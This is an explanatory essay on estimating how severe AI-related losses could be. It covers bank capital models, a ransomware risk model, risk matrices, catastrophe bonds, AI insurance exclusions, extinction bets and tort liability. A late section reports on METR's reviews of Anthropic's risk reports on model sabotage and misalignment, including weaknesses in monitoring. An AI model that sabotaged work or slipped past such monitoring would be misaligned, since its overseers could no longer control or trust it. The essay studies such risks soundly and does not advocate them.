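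Banks hold capital to absorb losses they don't expect. Part of this capital covers operational risk, the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems or from outside events. Operational risk includes fraud and lawsuits. In 2004 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, allowed large banks to calculate this part of their capital with their own models. The models had to estimate the total annual loss that a bank would exceed in only one year in a thousand. Banks needed at least five years of their own loss data, or three when they first adopted the approach. They also used losses at other banks, expert scenarios and assessments of their internal controls.

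Most of the models followed the same recipe:

1. Divide losses into categories, such as external fraud in retail banking.
2. For each category, fit one distribution to the number of losses per year and another to their size, often with a generalised Pareto tail.
3. Simulate a very large number of years by drawing a number of losses and then a size for each.
4. Combine the categories, with an assumption about how often bad years coincide, and read off the total that only one simulated year in a thousand exceeds.

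Suppose a bank has 25 losses a year above €1 million and must hold enough capital to cover the worst year in a thousand. When the tail is heavy, that year is usually bad because of one enormous loss, so the capital needed is roughly the size that only one loss in 25,000 exceeds. Five years of records give the bank only 125 losses from which to estimate that size. The record would have to be 200 times as long to contain, on average, one loss that large.

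If the sizes follow a power law and the best estimate of the tail exponent α is 1.2, the required capital is

€1 million × 25,000^(1/1.2) ≈ €4.6 billion

The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions that the same data could support, or after one more loss.

| Assumption | Capital |
|---|---|
| Power law, best estimate (α = 1.2) | €4.6 billion |
| Lower end of the 95% interval (α = 1.0) | €25 billion |
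| Upper end of the 95% interval (α = 1.42) | €1.3 billion |
| Best estimate after one more loss, of €5 billion | €8.6 billion |
| Log-normal curve instead of a power law | About €0.5 billion |

The interval spans a factor of 20, and one new loss nearly doubles the estimate. The last row shows a worse problem, because a bank could choose the log-normal curve. Fitted to the amounts above €1 million, this curve agrees with the best-estimate power law on the median loss and on the loss that one in 20 exceeds. For the loss that one in 100 exceeds, the curves give about €34 million and €46 million. With 125 losses, only the largest one or two could help distinguish the curves, yet choosing the log-normal over the power law cuts the bank's capital by about nine-tenths.

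Capital is expensive, so banks had a reason to prefer the lower estimate. They had many other choices to make, such as where the tail should begin, whether a rival's huge loss was relevant to them, and how often to assume that bad years in different categories would coincide. Even if nobody cheats, low estimates will survive when managers question every high one and accept every low one.

Outcomes could hardly correct this. If a bank's figure for a one-in-a-thousand-year loss is really a one-in-a-hundred-year loss, the bank still has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without exceeding it. Regulators could learn more by pooling banks. A hundred banks over ten years should exceed correct figures about once in total, and figures with that error about ten times. But bad years at different banks often have the same cause. Several American banks paid large settlements over mortgages sold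 before the financial crisis, including $16.65 billion that Bank of America agreed to pay in 2014. A bank that fitted its model to five quiet years before the crisis would have had little data to suggest such a loss.

In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the models. Its reasons were their complexity and the wide variety of modelling practices, which made banks' capital figures hard to compare and had eroded confidence in them. The replacement, agreed in December 2017, is a formula:

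capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

Here B depends on the bank's income and size, and L is 15 times its average annual operational loss over ten years. A bank with a B of €1.47 billion and average losses of €100 million a year needs about €1.5 billion in capital. A single €5 billion loss raises the ten-year average to €600 million and the required capital to €2.6 billion.

That is still a large jump, so the formula's main advantage is consistency rather than stability. Two banks with the same accounts and the same losses now get the same capital requirement, and neither can lower it by choosing a different curve. In return, the Committee gave up measuring the tail of each bank's losses. National regulators may even ignore past losses and set capital equal to B, as the European Union has done. This seems reasonable for a capital rule, since a rough number that nobody can manipulate may protect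 depositors better than a precise one that can't be checked, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how bad a loss could get.

Florida's regulators had several advantages over bank regulators. One hurricane produces claims from thousands of houses, while a bank may suffer one very large fraud in a generation. Florida also makes modellers use common inputs. If bank regulators had given every bank the same 125 losses and asked for a capital figure, the spread of answers would have shown how much the figure depended on modellers' choices. Interests in Florida also conflict, because a high loss estimate supports higher premiums and the state's consumer advocate, who sits on the Commission, has reason to challenge it, whereas nearly everyone inside a bank gained from a lower estimate.

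### Which lessons apply to AI

Testing a model's parts separately should work for some AI harms. An analyst of AI-assisted fraud can measure how many people receive a convincing message, how many of them pay and how much they lose, without waiting for a record-breaking fraud. If an AI service that thousands of companies rely on failed for a day, analysts could use those companies' losses to estimate a damage function relating hours of disruption to lost income, much as insurers do with losses from damaged houses. The function would be most reliable for outages similar to those already seen.

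It would also help if an organiser gave several modelling teams the same inputs, such as the same attack and list of hospitals, and asked each for a distribution of losses. The banks' experience suggests that a developer shouldn't choose the shape of the tail itself if a high estimate would subject it to costly safeguards.

Exposure is a harder problem, because no public list shows which hospitals, banks and power companies depend on which AI models, or what those models are permitted to do. Better records could solve it. Clark recalls that insurers once described property by five-digit postal code and now often supply exact coordinates. Governments could similarly require operators of critical services to report the AI systems they rely on. Those records would need constant updating. Even for buildings, which change slowly, changes in exposure can greatly affect loss estimates. Howard (2026),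 in *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually*, reports that Verisk raised its modelled average annual insured loss by $19 billion in a year, mainly because of growth in property and insured values, although no hurricane had made landfall in the United States in 2025.

The lack of a stable hazard is more serious. The climate is changing, but hurricanes obey the same physics as they did in 1926 and don't adapt to building codes. Criminals do adapt to defences, and the AI systems they use can improve greatly within a year. Suppose the typical size of an AI-enabled loss doubles every year while the shape of the distribution stays the same, with α equal to 1. An analyst who pools the last five years of losses will underestimate the chance of any very large loss next year about fivefold. Adding the five years before those doubles the error, whereas a longer record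 nearly always improves estimates for hurricanes.

The first step in a catastrophe model is to build a set of possible events. This step is missing for a loss of control over an advanced AI system because, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, nobody has yet imagined many of the events the set would have to contain. A hurricane modeller can simulate a storm worse than any on record because its wind would still damage roofs. Someone modelling a loss of control would have to invent the events, decide which parts of society were exposed and guess how much damage each would suffer. A computer could still turn those inputs into a smooth exceedance curve down to one chance in 10,000, but ordinary years would provide no data comparable to roof damage for checking it.

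## Auditing the severity model behind an AI risk estimate

An auditor can check how a risk model estimates harm without waiting for a catastrophe. Someone chose every number in the model, usually from a survey, a past case or an expert's guess, so others can check the source and see whether they would have chosen the same number.

The most detailed public models of AI risk are about cyberattacks. They follow the December 2025 methodology of Murray and colleagues, which multiplies the frequency of triggering events, the probability that the whole sequence of steps succeeds, and the harm if it does. The modellers start with attackers who get no real help from AI and estimate each term from past cases and published statistics. Experts then estimate how the terms would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks of a stated difficulty. For each term, an expert gives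 a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for each term from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce a distribution of expected yearly harm.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They advise against using the exact results for decisions. They published their full working for one kind, ransomware attacks on small companies, so anyone can retrace it.

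### From a survey of victims to $102 million a year

In this scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. Without AI, the model has 10 such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. An attempt has to get through nine uncertain steps and succeeds 6.4% of the time, and each success does about $0.8 million of harm:

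10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The harm per attack is the sum of a recovery cost and a ransom. The recovery cost of $650,000 is a rounded figure from a 2025 survey by the security company Sophos, which reported $638,000 for companies of about this size. The ransom took three steps:

1. Sophos reported an average payment of $106,000 for companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million.
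2. Murray and colleagues treated this as a median. To turn it into a mean, they multiplied it by the ratio of mean to median in the previous year's survey, $1.7 million to $0.33 million, and got about $550,000.
3. Only about 30% of victims pay, so the average over all victims is $165,000.

Adding the two parts gives $815,000. An auditor would probably object to the second step, because the ratio of about 5 is for the ransoms criminals demanded, not those companies paid. The same appendix gives a ratio of about 2 for payments by companies of all sizes, which would cut the $165,000 to about $64,000. Elsewhere, the appendix cites the same survey for an average payment of $330,000 instead of $106,000. Using that higher average would raise the $165,000 to about $510,000.

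The recovery cost makes up 80% of the harm, so it deserves more attention. A year earlier, Sophos had reported $1.5 million for companies with these revenues, and using that number would double the harm per attack. Sophos also asked each company about its most significant attack, so all of these figures probably overstate the cost of a typical attack.

Murray and colleagues checked their result against an outside total. They scaled up the gangs' ransom income to cover all ransomware gangs and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted worldwide for 2024. This gives some support to their estimate of the number of attacks multiplied by the average ransom, but half as many attacks with ransoms twice as large would have passed the same check. The check also leaves out recovery costs.

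To test whether reviewers catch bad estimates, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer and covered probabilities, not the amount of harm. It would be easy to repeat it for harm by giving a reviewer a recovery cost that is five times too high.

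### How much of the increase is severity?

The table shows what AI changes in the ransomware model. The middle column is for the best AI of October 2025, and the last is for AI that can solve even the hardest benchmark tasks the study used. The inputs are the study's most likely values. The success rates with AI, the harm per attack and the last row come from multiplying them.

| | No AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
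|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Successful attacks per year | 128 | 282 | 623 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Ransom, if the victim pays | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Share of victims who pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Harm per successful attack | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
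| Total per year | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

In this model, AI raises the number of successful ransomware attacks 2.2-fold and then 4.9-fold, but it raises the harm from each one by only 12% and then 16%. Most of the increase in total harm therefore comes from attacks becoming more common. Someone who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that AI makes each attack several times worse.

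These estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five invented security experts. Nine of the 43 human experts the team approached also worked through this scenario in a two-round Delphi study. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the harm, were as much as 70% lower. The humans' estimates sometimes produced an increase in total risk more than ten times as large. The increases of 12% and 16% could therefore be much too small. For the other eight scenarios, only the simulated experts estimated the effect of AI, so there are no human estimates to compare theirs with.

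The human experts disagreed about how much AI could increase the severity of attacks. Some thought it could hardly raise ransoms or recovery costs. They argued that gangs already ask for what a company can afford, and that an intruder with administrator rights on a small company's network can already reach nearly everything. Others imagined nastier attacks, such as threats to harm a hospital's patients, that could bring in far larger payments. Yearly records of what victims of a given size pay would help settle this, and researchers could collect them without waiting for a catastrophe.

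Splitting attacks into separate scenarios can also hide a change in severity. The study has one scenario for small companies and another for large ones. Suppose there are 90 attacks on small companies at $0.8 million each and 10 on large ones at $8 million each, for an average of $1.5 million. If AI lets criminals move ten attacks from small companies to large ones, the average rises to $2.2 million, although the harm per attack hasn't changed in either scenario. The study found no clear sign of such a shift for ransomware, but it found some sign of one for attacks on power grids.

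The published totals with and without AI also can't be compared directly, because they were calculated differently. The total without AI, $102 million, is a product of most likely values, while the most likely total with the AI of October 2025, $103 million, is the peak of a very lopsided simulated distribution. The small gap between them therefore doesn't show that AI adds almost nothing. When we calculate both totals as products of most likely values, as in the table, AI more than doubles the total.

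### A range for the average is not a range for losses

With the AI of October 2025, the simulation's 90% interval for yearly harm runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion. This interval describes how unsure the simulated experts are about the average year, so its upper end is not the damage in a one-in-twenty bad year. The method has no distribution for the size of a single attack, so it can't produce an exceedance curve.

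An expert's estimate of the average harm per attack can be too low if a few attacks do most of the damage. Suppose one successful attack in 1,000 spreads through a shared supplier and costs $1 billion. That adds $1 million to the average harm per attack, which more than doubles it. With 128 successful attacks a year, there would still be a 53% chance of no such disaster in five years, so an expert who relied on recent experience could easily leave it out. Murray and colleagues expect the damage per attack to have a fat tail, and recommend modelling that tail separately rather than relying on experts to allow for it when they estimate an average.

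The curve they fit to quantities such as damage, called a PERT distribution, also has a fixed maximum. If a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum, its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the most likely harm is $1 million and the minimum is $0.5 million. The mean is $2.25 million if the maximum is $9 million, and $1.25 million if the maximum is $3 million. Narrowing the range in this way cuts the expected harm by 44% without changing the best guess. Similarly, in the study's scenario of espionage by a leading state, AI appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the model without AI.

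### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Modellers can draw on thousands of past ransomware victims but almost no victims of bioterrorism. Luca Righetti's 2025 report on bioterrorism starts from a hypothetical test result. As Murray and colleagues describe it, he supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and estimates how much more likely this would make an epidemic started by a lone terrorist.

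Estimating expected deaths also requires the size of the epidemic, which can easily affect the result more than all the earlier steps. If the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises by one percentage point and it would kill 100,000 people, expected deaths rise by 1,000 a year. The increase is 49,000 with the average toll in Cirillo and Taleb's record of epidemics, 4.9 million, and 140,000 with the 14 million implied by Corral's curve for the same record. A laboratory trial with students could test the first part of such an estimate, but it would provide no evidence about which death toll to use.

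Dark speculation, the proposal by Carpenter and colleagues to have underwriters price written disaster scenarios, is meant for harms with no record. The agency that writes the scenarios combines the underwriters' answers with evidence from real events, publishes each scenario with the revised estimate, and starts on the next. The underwriters work separately from the writers, which seems wise because someone who has spent weeks making a disaster sound plausible is a poor judge of how likely it is.

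But the writers still greatly influence severity. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and leaves it in 20 New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 riders. The underwriters can judge how many of the 5,000 would die, but the writer has already decided how many are exposed. Comparing what two teams independently write about the same threat would show how much this choice matters.

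Any one detailed story is also very unlikely. If a nerve-agent attack on some subway has a 1% chance, and one such attack in 1,000 would match the story, the story has a 1 in 100,000 chance. A modeller who enters only that figure understates the risk of an attack by a factor of 1,000. The underwriters need to know which class of events the story represents, and to give a range of losses for that class.

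The paper's mathematical model assumes a finite average loss, so anyone who uses it for harms with very heavy tails should state a cap on the loss and try more than one cap. Auditors could also test the underwriters with seed questions about real disasters.

### What multiplying scores loses

Other risk assessments use bands instead of numbers. In the version of probabilistic risk assessment that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted for AI, the analyst estimates likelihood as

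P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm, if someone misuses it)

and chooses a severity level somewhere between marginal and globally catastrophic. A matrix then converts the two into one of ten risk levels. Broad bands are an honest way to express great uncertainty, as long as people remember how broad they are. If the likelihood is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 and the toll is between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, expected deaths could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10.

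Many organisations also number their likelihood and severity bands and multiply the two numbers. For example, each step up a five-point likelihood scale might mean an event is ten times as likely, and each step up a five-point severity scale might mean 100 times as many deaths.

| Event | Chance per year (score) | Deaths (score) | Product of scores | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
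| Local | 1 in 10 (5) | 1,000 (2) | 10 | 100 |
| Regional | 1 in 100 (4) | 100,000 (3) | 12 | 1,000 |
| Global | 1 in 100,000 (1) | 1 billion (5) | 5 | 10,000 |

The global catastrophe has the lowest score but the highest expected harm. The scores give only the order of the bands, so multiplying them ignores how far apart the bands are. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that such matrices can do worse than choosing at random when more severe events are less likely, as is usual for catastrophes.

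AI companies' own safety frameworks are often vaguer than this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of them against 65 criteria. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. The graders work at SaferAI, which also developed the cyber models, so they may favour numbers, and they judged what companies had written down, not what they do. Even with these limitations, a severity threshold without a unit seems very hard to audit.

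In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", while noting that the evidence could still support "very low". If a risk matrix scored these labels as 1 and 2, the risk score would double. But we can't tell from the labels alone whether the risk itself doubled, rose tenfold or stayed the same, or whether the change was in likelihood or severity.

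### What an outside reviewer could establish

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The earliest was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its models did not pose a significant risk of actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and also drew on its own measurements of the length of software tasks that the model can complete.

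In October 2026 METR published its review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This finding is useful even with no outcome to score. If the risk is low for that reason, the conclusion needs rechecking for each more capable model. It also depends mostly on capabilities, which outsiders can measure.

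The review also shows the value of access. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report could not have learned this.

METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so its agreement is limited evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a reviewer would agree with 95% of the reports that correctly call a risk low and 70% of those that wrongly do. The reviewer's agreement would then multiply the odds that the risk is low by only about 1.4.

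It also provides hardly any evidence about severity. To review severity, METR would need a claim about it, such as Anthropic's probabilities for several sizes of loss if one of its models caused a catastrophe.

### A checklist for the auditor

1. Date and freeze the model. The modellers should deposit the inputs, code and results with someone else before the period they cover begins. Otherwise they can adjust a failed forecast until it fits. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions before experiments on how much AI helps attackers. They also expect one predicted increase, in ransomware attempts per gang, to be large enough for security firms to notice. In the table above, that increase is only 25%, so the frozen version should state how large a change would count as a success.

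2. Source every severity input. For each number, the modellers should record where it comes from, which year and which victims it covers, and whether it is a mean or a median. A second person should then try to reproduce it from the source alone. Where the source is an expert's judgement, the record should include the expert's reasons and range.

3. Test the inputs on events that didn't involve AI. An auditor of the ransomware model could take insurance claims from attacks before 2023, when criminals made little use of AI, and compare the actual recovery costs with the $650,000 in the model. The claims should be ones that the modellers haven't used. Florida already requires a similar test of hurricane models. If the harm figure is wrong without AI, every estimate of what AI adds will inherit the error.

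4. Publish which input drives the tail. A simple way to find out is to raise each input to its highest plausible value in turn. In the ransomware model without AI, this multiplies the yearly total by 4 for the number of gangs, 2.5 for attempts per gang, 2 for the recovery cost and 1.3 for the ransom. The auditor should then raise several at once, and repeat the exercise with a heavier tail for the size of a single attack.

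5. Log every revision. Each entry should give the old value, the new value, the reason, and the effect on both the average harm and the chance of an extreme loss. Stelling and colleagues found company frameworks whose commitments had become weaker between versions, with no record of changes to explain why. METR set a better example with its review of the Opus 4.6 report. When Anthropic sent it a revised version, METR reviewed that too and published an appendix on how its two reviews differed. A log also lets an auditor count how many revisions lowered the estimate and how many raised it. If nearly all of them lowered it, the auditor should ask whether anyone looked as hard for errors in the other direction.

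## Putting money on magnitude

An investor who doubts a number can bet against it, whereas an auditor can only object. If a company puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion AI-enabled cyberattack at 0.1%, it should be willing to sell a year's insurance against one for 1% of the sum insured. Someone who puts the chance at 20% should be willing to buy that insurance at 6%. Whether they trade at the market price is evidence of what they really believe, and it is available before any attack happens.

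### What the price of a catastrophe bond bounds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of a disaster to investors. The investors put money in a trust and receive the interest it earns, plus a yearly payment called the spread. If the disaster happens, the insurer gets some or all of the money in the trust.

Consider an invented one-year bond for $100 million. Investors lose everything if a single AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $10 billion of insured losses. The spread is 6%, and a modelling firm puts the chance of such an attack at 2%. If the true chance is p, the investors' expected profit, beyond the interest, is in millions of dollars

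6 − 100p

If the chance is 2%, investors expect to make $4 million, and at 6% they break even. Investors who buy the bond to make money must therefore believe that the chance is below 6%.

Most cover pays out gradually over a range of losses, called a layer. Suppose the investors lose nothing if losses stay below $10 billion, everything if losses reach $15 billion, and a proportionate share in between. Their expected loss, as a share of the bond, is the average of the exceedance curve between those two points. A 6% spread implies that investors put the chance of reaching $15 billion below 6%, but they could put the chance of reaching $10 billion above 6%.

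Investors charge for bearing risk, so the 6% is not itself a forecast. They could lose everything at once, perhaps in a year when their other investments are also doing badly, and they know the model may be wrong. Suppose one investor believes the 2%, but a dollar lost in the disaster would hurt her as much as three dollars lost in an ordinary year. With losses weighted that way, she needs a spread of about 5.8% to break even. Another investor believes the chance is 4% and counts a dollar lost in the disaster as 1.5 ordinary dollars. He needs about 5.9%. The two spreads are almost the same, so nobody can infer from the spread alone which probability an investor believes.

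The invented bond is fairly typical. According to Artemis, catastrophe bonds had an average spread of 5.72% and an average expected loss of 2.39% in May 2026. The charge for risk can also change independently of expected losses. Artemis also reports that yields rose from 5.14% to 5.98% in the first quarter of that year, while expected losses rose only from 2.39% to 2.45%. Someone who read yields as probabilities would have thought that disasters had become 16% more likely, when the modelled increase was under 3%.

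The charge would probably be larger for AI. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. But leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 since ChatGPT's launch, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. An AI disaster could therefore reduce the value of investors' shares and bonds at the same time.

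Bond prices for two sizes of loss contain some information about severity. If a bond that pays out above $10 billion in losses has a spread of 6%, and a second that pays out only above $100 billion has a spread of 1.5%, the ratio of the spreads suggests that a quarter of attacks causing at least $10 billion in losses would reach $100 billion. This assumes that investors charge the same multiple of expected loss on both bonds, but they usually charge a higher multiple for more remote risks. If the multiples are three and five, the chances of a payout are 2% and 0.3%, and the share falls to 15%.

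Some researchers have suggested using the prices of catastrophe bonds to estimate AI's worst risks. Trout and colleagues doubt that this would work well, because AI companies know far more about their systems than investors do, and someone would still have to do the costly work of assessing the risk. If every investor relies on the same modelling firm, the price is mostly that firm's estimate plus a charge.

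### When the trigger misses the loss

A bond also needs a rule for when it pays. Payment can depend on the insurer's own losses, on an index such as losses across the whole industry, or on a physical measurement such as wind speed. Using an index or a measurement makes the bond quicker to settle and the payment harder for the insurer to inflate, but the payment may not match the insurer's own loss. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk.

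Suppose an AI bond pays if a major model provider is offline for more than 24 hours, and the chance of that is 2%. The chance of a $10 billion loss is also 2%, but half of those losses would have another cause, such as a model that stays online and gives subtly wrong answers for a month. The bond would then fail to pay for half of the $10 billion losses, and half of its payments would follow outages that did much less damage. Its price bounds the chance of a long outage, and anyone who quotes it as the chance of a $10 billion loss would be right only by coincidence. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, so a bond that required the fault to last two hours would have paid nothing.

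*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason no catastrophe bond for AI exists. It considers outages, withdrawn models and a threshold for total claims as triggers, but the market hasn't accepted any of them.

Even a bond tied to actual insured losses can miss most of the harm. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars. Lost property accounted for $42 billion and lost lives for $14 billion. Most of the rest came from frightened consumers and a slower economy, and insurers made those losses worse by suddenly withdrawing coverage.

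### AI insurance in 2026

For most AI losses there is no separate price to read. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover. They never priced the risk, so the premiums contain no forecast of it. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so has an interest in the subject.)

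Many insurers are now excluding AI from these policies. In January 2026, Verisk introduced standard wording that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley went further, with what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for several kinds of policy. By July, US regulators had approved over 80% of the exclusions insurers had filed. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were still spreading and that most clients hadn't checked their policies. But in Britain, some insurers are rewriting policies to state that they do cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

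Companies can also buy dedicated AI cover, but only up to about $50 million. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the visible positions insurers had taken, 53% were cover, 27% were silent and 20% were exclusions. These figures come largely from marketing material, so they overstate what insurers would pay. Cover also doesn't match how often harms have occurred. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, which caused none of 3,054 recorded incidents, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent type of recent incident.

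Insurers' main stated reason is that many losses could arrive together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has argued that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but can't easily price a mistake by an AI provider that hits thousands of customers at once. Three providers account for over 80% of the business market for AI models. Insurers also have little experience to go on. By mid-2026, two of the main specialist firms had sold AI cover for less than two years, and the technology changes faster than claims data arrive.

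Allianz Commercial, a large insurer, warned in November that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure (Rosanes 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*). AI losses are falling under existing cyber, liability and directors' policies. This makes the tail harder to estimate, because the most informative AI loss of the year could be a single large one filed under "cyber".

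### What a refusal to quote shows

Insurers' retreat from AI coverage is only limited evidence that AI disasters would be enormous, because insurers may also withdraw when many modest losses could occur at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure this year. Expected claims are $10 million. If the failures are independent, claims have only about a 1 in 600 chance of exceeding $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, expected claims are still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

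An insurer with $200 million of capital would sensibly refuse to cover many customers against a failure that could hit them all at once. Its refusal shows that it takes such a failure seriously and thinks the claims could exceed its capital. But it would also refuse if the claims could reach $100 billion, so its refusal doesn't show how far above $200 million they could go.

An insurer may also refuse to cover AI for reasons unrelated to large losses. If customers will pay at most 3% of the sum insured and the insurer wants 4%, there is no sale. That 4% could be an expected loss of 3% plus 1% for expenses and profit, or an expected loss of 1% plus 3% because the insurer has no data. The insurer may worry that only reckless companies will apply, or that courts will interpret its wording too generously. An exclusion for all generative AI removes cover for a chatbot's trivial mistakes as well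 as for large losses.

An insurer's willingness to sell coverage is equally limited evidence about severity. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same whether the customer loses $50 million or $50 billion, so its price doesn't reflect the difference. It would be more informative to ask insurers who decline to sell what price they would accept at several limits, and why.

### If the government takes the top layer

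Trout and colleagues think private insurers could, with difficulty, cover a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but not a much larger one. One of their models for covering larger losses is the Price-Anderson Act, which covers American nuclear accidents in three layers. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for anything beyond that. They also suggest a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers. Leung and colleagues expect a government scheme to come last, because no AI disaster has yet forced one.

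A government backstop makes insurance easier to buy, but private prices then stop reflecting the most extreme losses. Insurers who never pay above a certain amount have no reason to study larger losses. The government could charge for the losses it covers, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a well-designed backstop could work like a tax on the risk, while a bad one would encourage recklessness. The nuclear precedent isn't encouraging, because the government set its fees by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so making a plant safer didn't lower its fee.

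### Bets on the end of the world

No insurer can pay out after human extinction, but two people can bet on it if the doubter pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. The pessimist can therefore spend the money before any extinction, whereas a correct forecast of extinction could only be scored afterward.

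Let q be the chance that the world ends by the deadline, and r the yearly interest rate above inflation. The bet lasts about 13 years, so each side breaks even when

2(1 − q) = (1 + r)¹³

| Interest rate above inflation | Break-even chance of the end by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

If both men can borrow and save at 2%, the bet suggests that Yudkowsky puts the chance above 35% and Caplan puts it below, but not by how much. If the rate is 5.5%, the bet is an ordinary loan, which a borrower with no fear of AI could accept.

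*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a later bet with steeper terms. The writer, a doubter, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn or his heirs must repay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. The money doubles in under four years, so at 4% interest Colbourn breaks even only if the chance of human extinction by then is about 42%. The writer puts the yearly risk at one in ten million and would presumably have accepted far worse terms, so the bet hardly tests that estimate.

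These calculations assume that the pessimist will repay the money. If Caplan had seen a 20% chance of never being repaid, his acceptance at 2% interest would imply that he put the chance of the world ending below 19% rather than below 35%. The pessimist also has to spend the money early, because he gains nothing from being right if he saves it for the repayment. The stake of $100 is also small enough that either man might have taken the bet for the publicity.

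The bets are also a poor test of severity. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan explains that the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still on its surface, so Yudkowsky would still owe the $200 if AI killed 99% of humanity. For smaller catastrophes, people could use ordinary bets at several thresholds, because someone would survive to pay.

### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

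Bets and bonds need two willing parties, but a court can force a developer to pay. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* summarises law professor Gabriel Weil's proposal to use this power for harms that no developer or insurer could pay for. When an AI system causes a smaller, related harm, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. Developers would also be liable without proof of negligence, and would have to carry more insurance the more dangerous their systems could be.

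Suppose the carelessness behind a certain kind of accident leads to five such accidents, on average, for every 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic loss is $100 million, so the developer should pay an extra $20 million for each accident. If the catastrophe would instead cost $10 trillion, the extra charge is $200 million. The numbers become hard to handle for extinction. With 8.2 billion people and $10 million per life, even a one in a billion chance is an expected loss of $82 million.

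A court would therefore need the estimate that experts can't agree on. Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that courts' estimates would be improvised, vary widely and ignore much of the available information. He adds that damages for risks that never materialised might be unconstitutional, and that developers might rather spend money on lawyers than on safety.

Weil replies partly by treating the estimate as a technical problem. He offers a formula for the damages and asks AI safety researchers to help supply its inputs. In answer to comments, he also narrows the proposal so that punitive damages would apply only to the extent that the best precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. These damages might be high if the developer could have prevented an accident with better control of its AI agents, but should be close to zero if a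 simple filter for offensive language would have prevented it. The limit also discourages developers from suppressing small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil concedes that the plan works poorly if developers expect few small accidents before a catastrophe.

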